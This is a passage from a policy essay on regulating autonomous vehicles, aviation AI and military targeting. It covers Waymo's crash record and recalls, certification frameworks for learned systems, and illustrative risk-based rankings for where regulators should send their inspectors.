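The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact. Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance does not plausibly explain the gap between 3 and 58.

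Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but its crash data are public and the method comes from peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The staff made one adjustment that clearly favours Waymo. Because people don't report every crash, they assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police records and raised the human rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

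IIHS independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million driverless miles, it counted 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, 68% fewer than human drivers had (interval roughly 59% to 75%). The researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough to count, but even if they had wrongly left out one crash for every one they included, Waymo would still have had 36% fewer. Results varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

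IIHS had to get the mileage figures from Waymo because companies must report crashes but not miles. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates or infer them from Waymo's good record.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. It has no separate result for deaths because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles, as the earlier calculation of 275 million miles suggests. The human average includes drunk and exhausted people in old cars. This is the right comparison for estimating the effect on today's roads, but a sober driver in a new car would be a stricter benchmark. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent car models, though the insurer Swiss Re did that study with Waymo.

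### School buses, roadworks and floods

A low average crash rate can hide repeated mistakes in rare situations. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo rolled out software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, describes how the cars stopped or slowed for a school bus but sometimes then drove on. This happened when the software classified them as being in the bus's way, which triggered an older feature meant to keep them from blocking buses.

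That feature had caused no such problem before the update, so testing only the new prediction method might not have revealed the fault. Waymo learned of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district complained that one car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which works out at one citation per 1.2 million miles, whereas Waymo has had one serious crash per 90 million miles. No car hit anyone in the incidents covered by the recall, so a regulator who looked only at crashes would have missed the problem.

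Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, but some continued to pass stopped school buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents came after Waymo finished the update, and NHTSA is examining whether it was adequate. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

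Errors at roadworks have been even harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp closure signs. Near San Francisco, they drove between cones, either because the software did not recognise the construction zone or because it prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume service on 25 June.

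Eight more cases of cars in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and that days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips everywhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the latest recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles and that the company still has no final remedy. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

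It takes time to show that such an update works. Eight cases in 37 days is about 0.22 a day. If nothing had changed, the chance of seeing no cases in the next $t$ days would be $e^{-0.22t}$, which falls to 5% after about 14 days. Waymo would therefore need about two weeks of normal freeway service without a case to be reasonably confident that an update had helped at all, and longer if cases tend to come in groups. Showing that the problem had become rare enough would take even longer.

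Restricting where self-driving cars operate is faster than fixing their software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's May 2026 recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. These restrictions don't require anyone to understand why the software misjudges water, but they protect people only from floods the company can predict.

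### What remote staff can do

Waymo describes remote assistance as a way for a car to get more information from a person in difficult or unusual situations. For example, someone looking through the car's cameras might confirm that a road is closed. The car keeps driving itself, so it does not depend on a fast radio link to steer.

This arrangement helps when the software detects its own uncertainty and the car can wait, but software that mistakes a construction zone for an open lane won't request help. Waymo's remedy in June included giving remote staff more ability to help once a car has entered a construction zone. But a car travelling at 65 mph would cover about 145 metres in the five seconds Cruise's staff took to connect after the San Francisco crash.

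Self-driving cars can also fail to respond correctly to people directing traffic before anyone can help remotely. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision that occurred after a Waymo followed a police officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view. A human driver would probably have remembered that the officer was still there.

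An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance follows good industry practice, but this finding does not show how often staff answer questions correctly. The crash record does not show this either. It reflects the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff, so it cannot show how safe either would be without the other.

### When one network does all the driving

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software worked in stages. One part labelled the objects around the car, another predicted their movements, and another planned what to do. In a simplified form, the software turned sensor data $x$ into a list of objects $o$, and the list into an action $a$:

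$$o = f(x), \qquad a = g(o)$$

The NTSB could see from $o$ that the label had kept changing. Waymo's engineers could similarly trace the school-bus fault to a prediction and the feature that acted on it.

In end-to-end driving, a single network learns to map sensor data directly to an action, $a = h_\theta(x)$. Tesla said in the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software that one such network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. The British company Wayve also builds its system this way. This approach is attractive because engineers do not have to decide in advance which objects matter, so the network may learn to respond to things they would have left out.

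An end-to-end driving system may not produce a list of detected objects for a regulator to inspect. If the car passes a stopped school bus, the regulator may be unable to tell whether it failed to notice the bus, misread the stop arm or learned that other drivers often keep going. Developers can also train the network to display the objects it detects, but the display may not match what determined the steering. Correcting one mistake in isolation is also harder, because retraining the network on more school buses can change how it drives in other situations.

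A regulator can still inspect the training data, operating limits and test results. It can also replay recorded situations with small changes to see which changes alter the car's behaviour. In the school-bus case, testers could use a simulation to retract the stop arm or add a child.

### Rules for automated vehicles

Regulators disagree mainly about how much a company has to prove before its cars carry passengers:

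| Rules | Check before use | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Safety standards for equipment, and recalls for defects | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorises vehicles and licenses operators | As safe as careful and competent human drivers, or safer | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
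| UN regulation on automated driving | National authorities approve the system | Audits, a safety case, tests and monitoring in use | Adopted in June 2026, expected to take effect in early 2027 |

US federal standards deal mostly with equipment, such as brakes and airbags, rather than how well software drives. NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. Firlej and Taeihagh note that, in its 2018 guidance, the federal transport department had already stopped treating a human driver as necessary. In 2025 the department announced plans to revise standards written on the assumption that every vehicle has a driver.

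States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and some require a permit. California's permit requirement gave it a quick way to act in November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state changed Waymo's permit after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". Before Waymo can return to freeways, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A state without a permit requirement would have had to rely on the company or on the federal recall process.

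The British law requires automated vehicles to drive as well as careful and competent drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. A fleet with few crashes might still fall short if it regularly passed stopped school buses. The law also makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for it. This would prevent some supervisors from being blamed for a system's design. In 2025 the government announced that companies could begin small passenger pilots in spring 2026, before the full system is ready.

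One version of the UN rules is for countries that have agreed to approve vehicles before sale, including Britain, Japan and EU members, and the other is for countries outside that agreement, such as the United States and China. Both require manufacturers to provide a safety case and continue monitoring. This suits learned systems better than a fixed driving test, which developers could train a car to pass. But inspectors will need the skill to challenge a manufacturer's safety case, and a country can adopt the rules much faster than it can train such inspectors.

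### Certifying learned systems in aircraft

Aviation regulators want to know both why software works and how often it fails. Under the main software standard, DO-178C, engineers write requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test that the code meets it. For the most critical functions, they also look for code that no requirement explains. A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Proving this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so regulators rely heavily on how engineers built the system.

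A neural network breaks the chain, since no requirement explains an individual weight. The European regulator, EASA, sorts AI by how the work and the authority are divided between the person and the machine:

| EASA level | Relation to the person | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive | Highlighting a runway in fog |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Suggesting an airport to divert to |
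| 2A | Carries out tasks towards the person's goal | Flying the diversion under the pilot's direction |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Proposing a new plan as the weather changes |
| 3A | Acts by itself, but a person can override it | Flying with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Acts by itself, and nobody can override it | Landing after the radio link fails |

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, which deal with Levels 1 and 2. Its draft guidance of June 2026 extends to remote or absent users. To replace the missing chain from requirement to code, EASA wants what it calls learning assurance:

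1. State the operating conditions and what the network has to achieve in them.
2. Show that the training and test data cover those conditions.
3. Document the training so that someone else can examine it.
4. Test the trained network on data kept separate from training.
5. Test it again on the aircraft's own computer.

Each step leaves something for an inspector to check. In the runway example, the inspector could count how many training images show fog, at which airports and from what angles. But the process depends on someone knowing which conditions matter. If nobody thinks of a runway with fresh snow beside it, the network can still fail even when the data satisfies every stated condition.

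The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out a more gradual approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The FAA prefers to extend existing rules, start with uses where a failure would do little harm, and learn from those uses. It also distinguishes AI whose training has ended, which stays the same after it is tested, from AI that continues to learn in service, which could change after it is approved. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate it.

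EASA's levels are more useful for oversight because they require a company to state what it expects the pilot to do. The FAA's approach may produce experience sooner. Both approaches still need tests of whether a pilot who is supposed to override the system can do so.

### Who decides in a pilotless air taxi

Eding Yi's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes a thunderstorm blocking an air taxi's route over a city. The radio link is poor, and another aircraft has entered the same corridor. Yi asks whether the onboard software, a remote operator or air traffic control should decide what happens next.

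Yi proposes that operators and regulators define in advance which decisions the software may make on its own, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency for people to review later. The aircraft should record the options it considered, and any transfer of authority should be a formal event. If the weather or the software changes, someone must also check that the permission still applies. These conditions are sensible, but they leave open the hardest question, which is who has the final word when two of the parties disagree.

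In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. A collision-avoidance device had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they followed the controller. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the device if its instructions conflict with a controller's. The device uses written rules instead of a trained network, but people working with AI systems also need to know in advance whether to follow the system or a person when the two conflict.

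Authority over an air taxi could be divided according to the time available for each decision. Two aircraft a kilometre apart and closing at 100 metres per second have ten seconds before they collide, so the software on board needs authority to avoid the collision. If the choice is between two landing sites five minutes away, the remote operator has time to confirm it. Air traffic control should decide which airspace is open, because only the controllers see all the traffic. If the aircraft loses its communication link, it should follow a plan that controllers already know, so that they can move other aircraft out of its way.

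### Whether removing the person is safer

The Tempe and Überlingen crashes both suggest that adding human authority does not always make a system safer. Whether removing it would help depends on what the person was contributing. Let $h$ be the rate of serious harm from the machine alone, $c$ the share of that harm a supervisor would prevent, and $m$ the rate of new harm the supervisor would cause, for example by taking over badly. Removing the supervisor is safer only if

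$$m > c\,h$$

Waymo had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so $h$ is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if remote staff count as part of the machine. If a supervisor in the car would prevent 30% of these crashes, removing the supervisor is safer only if supervisors would cause more than one serious crash per 300 million miles. Nobody has published the rate at which supervisors cause serious crashes. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS considered serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened with a supervisor, but we can't calculate a rate for comparison without the supervised mileage.

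Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars are safer than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This is the relevant comparison for a passenger who would otherwise drive, because a taxi company is unlikely to put a supervisor in every car. The record is strong enough to justify continuing the service on those streets, but not driving on freeways, which the comparison excludes and where recent updates have failed to keep cars out of closed lanes.

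A company that wants to remove the person from a new setting should have to show lower rates of serious harm there, using data that outsiders can check. It should also report dangerous mistakes that hurt no one, show that its results hold up after software updates, and show who will take over the person's other jobs, such as helping a passenger out of a car that has stopped in traffic.

Air-taxi companies will find it much harder to provide this evidence, because the pilots they replace set a higher standard than drivers do. Airlines have recently had roughly one fatal accident per five million flights. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, an air-taxi company would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident, or about 41 years at 1,000 flights a day. It could learn sooner how safe its software is by flying with a pilot on board and recording every time the pilot overrules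 the software. Investigators could then work out which interventions prevented an accident and which were unnecessary.

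## How regulators can set priorities across sectors

A government with 300 technical inspectors cannot examine every hospital tool, robotaxi fleet and targeting program, so it has to decide which uses to examine first. The usual approach is risk-based regulation, in which regulators concentrate on the most serious risks to their objectives. *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) traces the importance of this approach in British policy to a 2005 government review. Without stated criteria, regulators may set priorities by habit. The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* mentions a legal services regulator whose staff turned out to spend most of the summer inspecting firms by the seaside.

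### What to ask about each use

The earlier evidence on prediction, detection and intervention suggests eight questions:

- How many people does one uncaught error kill?
- How many times a year does someone rely on the system?
- How often is the situation unfamiliar to the system, and how often does it then make a dangerous error?
- How likely is a person to catch the error in time?
- Can anyone undo the result? A clinic can call a patient back after missing a slow disease, but an army can't undo an explosion.
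- Do many copies share the same fault, so that they fail together?
- Did the people at risk agree to it, and could they have refused?
- How many people would a delay harm, if people currently do the same job worse?

Article 7 of the EU AI Act already contains a similar list of criteria, which the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list in Annex III. They include how widely organisations use the system, whether a person can override it, how many people it could harm, whether they can opt out, and how large the benefits are. They don't include how often the system meets unfamiliar situations or whether many copies could fail together. Article 7 also doesn't weight the criteria. Its reversibility test doesn't distinguish a late diagnosis from a bombing, because harm to health or safety never counts as easy to reverse.

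Carmakers use a simpler method from ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Engineers separately estimate severity, exposure and controllability (roughly the chance that the driver or someone else can avoid the harm), then look up the resulting safety level without calculating a risk value, according to O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications*. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) suggested running experiments to improve the estimates of exposure and controllability in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a review for the US road safety regulator.

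Human oversight needs such experiments even more. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching the form of oversight to the risk, with a person on the loop for low-risk systems and in the loop for riskier ones. But *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that in military targeting, automation bias, incentives and political pressure undermine oversight that nominally meets the requirement for a human in the loop. Regulators ranking sectors should likewise give no weight to a human check until someone has measured its effect.

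### A formula for expected harm

The first four questions fit into one formula. The expected number of deaths a year from errors in unfamiliar situations is

$$H = N \times u \times e \times (1-c) \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of uses a year, $u$ is the share that involve an unfamiliar situation, and $e$ is the chance of a dangerous error in such a situation. The chance that a person catches the error in time is $c$, and the average number of deaths per uncaught error is $d$. The formula leaves out errors in familiar situations, which ordinary testing measures better.

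The table applies it to three hypothetical uses, and all the numbers are illustrative. The first column covers one army in one year of war, the second a set of tests for life-threatening diseases in which no clinician checks a negative result, and the third several large taxi fleets.

| Illustrative values | AI-assisted targeting | Autonomous diagnosis | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a year ($N$) | 5,000 targets | 10 million tests | 100 million trips |
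| Unfamiliar situations ($u$) | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous errors in them ($e$) | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Errors a person catches in time ($c$) | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Deaths per uncaught error ($d$) | 4 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| **Expected deaths a year ($H$)** | **240** | **360** | **2** |
| **Deaths in a bad worst case** | **100,000** | **500** | **50** |
| **Deaths prevented per inspector per year** | **0.24** | **0.30** | **0.50** |

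Each use comes first on one of the last three rows.

### Three ways to rank the same uses

Autonomous diagnosis ranks first by expected deaths. It misses 18,000 cases, of which one in 50 is fatal, so the expected toll is 360. Its lead over targeting depends on how many targeting errors officers catch. If they caught 10% instead of 40%, which seems possible when they spend 20 seconds on each target, the expected deaths from targeting would also be 360.

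Targeting ranks first by a wide margin when sectors are compared by their worst case. The figure of 500 for diagnosis assumes a faulty update that makes the tests miss 25,000 dangerous cases before anyone notices. The figure of 50 for taxis assumes an update that causes crashes across the fleets until the companies stop the cars. For targeting, the worst case is a war. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, warns of miscalculation and unintended escalation, and of weaker deterrence if nuclear states lose confidence that they could strike back after an attack. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo suggests that a single mistake could start such an escalation.

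The first ranking depends on the probability of that war, which nobody can measure. If mistaken targeting had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of starting a war that killed 100,000 people, it would add 100 expected deaths, leaving targeting just behind diagnosis at 340. At one in 500, it would add 200 and put targeting clearly ahead. Van Eikema Hommes suggests using severity alone when there is no statistically valid probability, as the aviation standard DO-178C does for software. That is reasonable for deciding how carefully to build one component, but a regulator who ranked whole sectors this way would have to give top priority to the sector with the most catastrophic scenario, however far-fetched.

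Faults shared by many copies of a system also matter more when regulators rank sectors by their worst case. An average of 360 deaths a year could mean about one death a day from unrelated errors, or 3,600 deaths once a decade from a fault shared by every copy. The formula gives the same result for both. A regulator worried about the second pattern can require companies to release each update to a few hospitals or cars first, which limits the worst case even if it doesn't change the average error rate.

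The last row of the table shows how much an inspector could achieve, assuming that two inspectors could prevent half of the taxi deaths, 300 could prevent a quarter of the diagnosis deaths, and 20 could prevent 2% of the targeting deaths. An inspector would save the most lives on taxis, because a handful of companies run the fleets and can correct every car with one update, while diagnosis involves many more devices spread over thousands of hospitals. But two inspectors on taxis would save only one life a year between them, so a government with 300 inspectors should send the other 298 to diagnosis, where they would save about 89.

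Targeting comes last on this measure only because inspectors have so little access. If a government let 50 inspectors read strike files and test the software, and they prevented a quarter of the deaths, they would save 60 lives a year, or 1.2 per inspector. Targeting would then move from last place to first. Ranking by preventable harm can therefore reward secrecy, because inspectors seem to be able to prevent little harm where they are denied access.

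None of these rankings includes the harm caused by delay. The 100 million taxi trips might cover 500 million miles, and at the 2013 American average, human driving over that distance would involve about 5.5 deaths. If the taxis caused three in total, delaying them for a year would lead to about 2.5 more deaths. The human baseline is harder to find for targeting. If AI replaces less accurate ways of choosing the same targets, delay could lead to more civilian deaths. But if it lets an army attack ten times as many targets, most of the strikes would not have happened without it, so there are no human-chosen strikes to compare them with.

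### Four ways to divide the work

Governments have tried several ways of deciding which AI systems to regulate. The EU sorts civilian uses into general risk classes. Britain and the United States rely mainly on regulators for each sector. Some American states put duties on the developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and treaties can limit particular uses across borders. They cover the three uses very differently:

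| Approach | AI-assisted targeting | Autonomous diagnosis | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU risk classes | Exempt | High-risk duties from August 2028 | Mostly left to vehicle law |
| UK and US sector regulators | The military supervises itself | Medical device regulators | Transport authorities |
| State laws on developers | Only indirectly, through the underlying model | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
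| International limits | Law of war, but no treaty on military AI | None specific to AI | UN technical rules, from early 2027 |

The EU AI Act leaves some products mainly to sector laws. Its *Annex I* divides products into Section A, which includes medical devices, and Section B, which includes aviation security and several kinds of vehicle. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, the Act's final provisions amend several laws, including those on car approval and civil aviation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that sector laws govern Section B products for most purposes and should in time include requirements that match the Act's. It also moves machinery from Section A to Section B. Of the three uses in the table, only diagnosis will face the Act's high-risk duties directly.

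Even there, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a tool before the AI Act's duties begin can go on selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2030 that has passed the checks in medical device law but not those in the AI Act. The rule also gives the manufacturer a reason not to fix a known weakness, because a significant redesign would trigger the full duties.

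General classes cover uses with no strong regulator, such as hiring, but sector regulators know their subject better. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) lists the British ones, including the MHRA for medical devices, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Their goals differ. The aviation authority, for instance, has to consider value for money and the environment as well as safety. An MHRA inspector can judge whether a missed bleed matters, but no sector regulator is responsible for comparing that risk with a robotaxi's. A body above them, such as a finance ministry, has to make that comparison when it divides the budget.

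The state laws focus first on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028.

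These laws focus on worst cases. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model's bad advice killed 360 patients in separate incidents, their deaths would not meet that definition. The laws also do little about most of the systems described so far, which, like a network that reads head scans, are far smaller than the models the laws cover. They are useful mainly for faults in a model that a hospital, a carmaker and an army all build on.

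International limits are the only approach that could bind opposing armies, but countries can refuse to join a treaty or later leave it. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention on landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five NATO members in eastern and northern Europe gave notice in 2025 that they would leave. In November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat. Any resulting treaty might also leave out decision support.

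### The EU's military exemption

The EU AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The main reasons, according to *Recital 24*, are that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force.

The first reason concerns who has the power to regulate, and it is strong under the EU's treaties. The second relies on international law, which fills only part of the gap. International law forbids a commander to attack civilians, but it doesn't specify how many unfamiliar vehicles a developer must include when testing a targeting program. Unless national defence ministries set such requirements themselves, military use has the weakest outside checks even though its worst case is the gravest.

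The exemption depends on the use, so the same software can move in and out of the Act's scope. If a company builds a drone that recognises people in thermal images and sells it only to an army, the Act doesn't apply. If the army lends the drone to a civilian rescue team, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the rescue team is supposed to make sure the system complies with any relevant duties. A product sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start, while a civilian product used by an army is exempt in that use. According to Verfassungsblog, the national security exemption is hard to apply because national security is difficult to separate from public security, which the Act covers.

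The rescue team would probably struggle to check the drone. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports that Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, is concerned that a review at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or trained the model, and some of the data may be secret. Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, replies that military AI already has to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. They can both be right, since a drone might be tested thoroughly under a military standard for finding soldiers in open country but hardly at all for finding children in a collapsed building. The EU also has no institution that tracks the AI systems it has helped to fund once a defence project ends.

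A U.S. Senate bill (2026) would require the defence secretary to categorise the military's autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to American personnel and civilians. It would therefore cover targeting software, which Directive 3000.09 does not. It would also require that operators be able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended or illegal ways. But the Pentagon would be categorising its own systems, and outsiders might never see the results.

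### Whether to ban AI weapons or test them

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, ranks AI-enabled weapons as the riskiest AI systems but argues against banning them. Her paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation supported by the Swiss government, is *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026). It charts AI systems by safety-criticality and by non-determinism, meaning how far a system's output can vary for the same input. Weapons that use generative AI are in the most dangerous corner, just above self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft, and robot vacuum cleaners are near the bottom.

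The chart broadly matches the worst-case ranking, but it leaves out how many people are exposed and whether anyone can catch an error. Non-determinism is also an imperfect stand-in for unpredictability, because a network with fixed weights can give the same wrong answer every time it encounters an unfamiliar vehicle.

Cummings bases her case for testing weapons on crashes of self-driving cars in San Francisco in 2023. In half of them, the car braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that wasn't there, and was hit from behind by another vehicle. In another 33%, the car responded badly to someone's unexpected action. The remaining 17% involved missed objects or poor planning. Cummings says developers had anticipated only this last group, and that the larger problems emerged on real roads. Armies that test weapons only in simulation may likewise miss the failures nobody thought to simulate. She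 therefore wants governments to build physical test ranges and share the results. She also wants them to certify weapons before use, because weapons move too fast for people to supervise them.

Some of this evidence is weak. Human drivers are also hit from behind in about 30% of their crashes, and a car that brakes for a real child can be hit too. Cummings says claims that AI drives better than people are false, since every company relies on remote staff. But Waymo's cars and staff together still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Her evidence on generative AI includes tests of GPT-4, which current models have long surpassed. The argument for physical testing still holds, because Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed lanes also emerged on real roads, after years of development.

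Cummings argues against a ban because the AI in a weapon is the same AI that works in a smart home device or plans an airliner's route. That is a good reason not to ban the technology, but it doesn't count against banning a particular use. The landmine treaty, for example, forbids a type of weapon without forbidding explosives. Cummings seems to accept this for one case. *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) called for a moratorium on generative AI that controls or guides weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. The two papers are compatible if the moratorium covers generative AI and the testing covers everything else, but then the later paper's argument against a ban applies only to a general ban.

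Her practical objection, that important countries stay out of such treaties, is stronger, but it doesn't make testing a substitute for them. Knowing from tests how often a weapon misidentifies a tractor doesn't settle whether an army should send that weapon into an area with civilians when nobody can call it back.

### Values hidden in the score

A formula that produces 240 and 360 contains many judgements about whose deaths to count, even though it looks objective. Baldwin and Black call the choice and ranking of risks "inescapably normative and political". They find that regulators' ideas about risk, their resources, and their need to protect their reputation all shape their priorities. The influence of ideas about risk is easy to see in this field. Firlej and Taeihagh observe that fear dominates the debate about autonomous weapons while hope dominates the debate about driverless cars,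 so officials in the two fields may see similar software very differently.

The formula counts every death equally, which hides a judgement about consent. Taxi passengers chose to get in, and many patients could ask for a doctor instead. Pedestrians have little choice about the risk from the taxi, and civilians near a target have even less. If a regulator gave a civilian's death more than 1.5 times the weight of a patient's, targeting would rank above diagnosis. The regulator cannot tell from the data whether 1.5 is the right weight.

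Regulators make these choices anyway, and The Regulatory Review argues that a risk-based approach can make them more coherent and explicit. An opponent can dispute the weight a score gives to consent, but it is much harder to dispute a choice when officials have simply kept visiting the same firms. A score can still mislead if the people who benefit from it supply the numbers. The Regulatory Review notes that each division of a regulator tends to describe its own area as high-risk, because this attracts staff. Another body should therefore check the inputs and publish a range as well as a best guess for each one.

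The public should also have a say in how much weight each sector gets. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces accepted levels of risk for defence systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, and argues that the levels for AI need democratic deliberation. Public deliberation works well for hospitals and taxis, where voters are also patients and pedestrians, but badly for military targeting, because the civilians at greatest risk live in another country and have no vote. This is one of the best arguments for even weak international limits.

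### One model in every sector

Dividing uses by sector can also hide the total harm from a flaw, because a single general-purpose model can draft medical notes, answer a driver's questions and summarise intelligence. Suppose a flaw in the model causes four deaths a year in each of five sectors, and each regulator investigates only problems that cause at least ten. No regulator would investigate, even though the flaw kills 20 people a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that failures in such models could spread to the products companies build on them.

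Regulating only the model would not solve this. The institute also notes that many risks come from what a particular system does in its setting, rather than from the underlying model's capabilities. An invented detail that is harmless in a draft speech is dangerous in a list of a patient's allergies. A developer needs to know how the model is used to measure the harm, and a hospital can't see that a bank has found the same flaw.

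The two kinds of rule therefore complement each other. Developers could report flaws to a central office, which would warn every sector regulator and receive incident reports from them in return. The Digital Omnibus partly centralises supervision by making the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervision. National authorities still supervise a system that a hospital supplier builds on another company's model, so exchanging reports matters most for systems of that kind.

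### The order each weighting supports

With the illustrative numbers, the choice of weighting leads to these orders:

| What the government cares about most | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Diagnosis | Targeting | Taxis |
| The worst case | Targeting | Diagnosis | Taxis |
| Deaths prevented per inspector, without access to military files | Taxis | Diagnosis | Targeting |
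| Deaths prevented per inspector, with access | Targeting | Taxis | Diagnosis |
| Deaths of civilians in war, counted double | Targeting | Diagnosis | Taxis |

A government that wants to minimise expected deaths should begin by having inspectors check random samples of negative results from autonomous tests. A government that fears the worst case should begin with the strikes and intelligence reports that could start a war, and require a check against independent evidence before anyone acts on them. A government that wants the quickest results from its inspectors' time should first make taxi companies report dangerous errors and mileage, then move most of its staff to hospitals. A government with either of the last two priorities should get inspectors into military programmes before hiring more for civilian work.

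Taxis are last in three of the five rankings, mainly because there are still few of them. If the number of trips grew a hundredfold and nothing else changed, expected deaths would rise from 2 to 200 a year, close to the figure for targeting. A regulator should therefore recalculate the rankings at least once a year, and sooner if a company plans to expand quickly into places where its cars have never driven.
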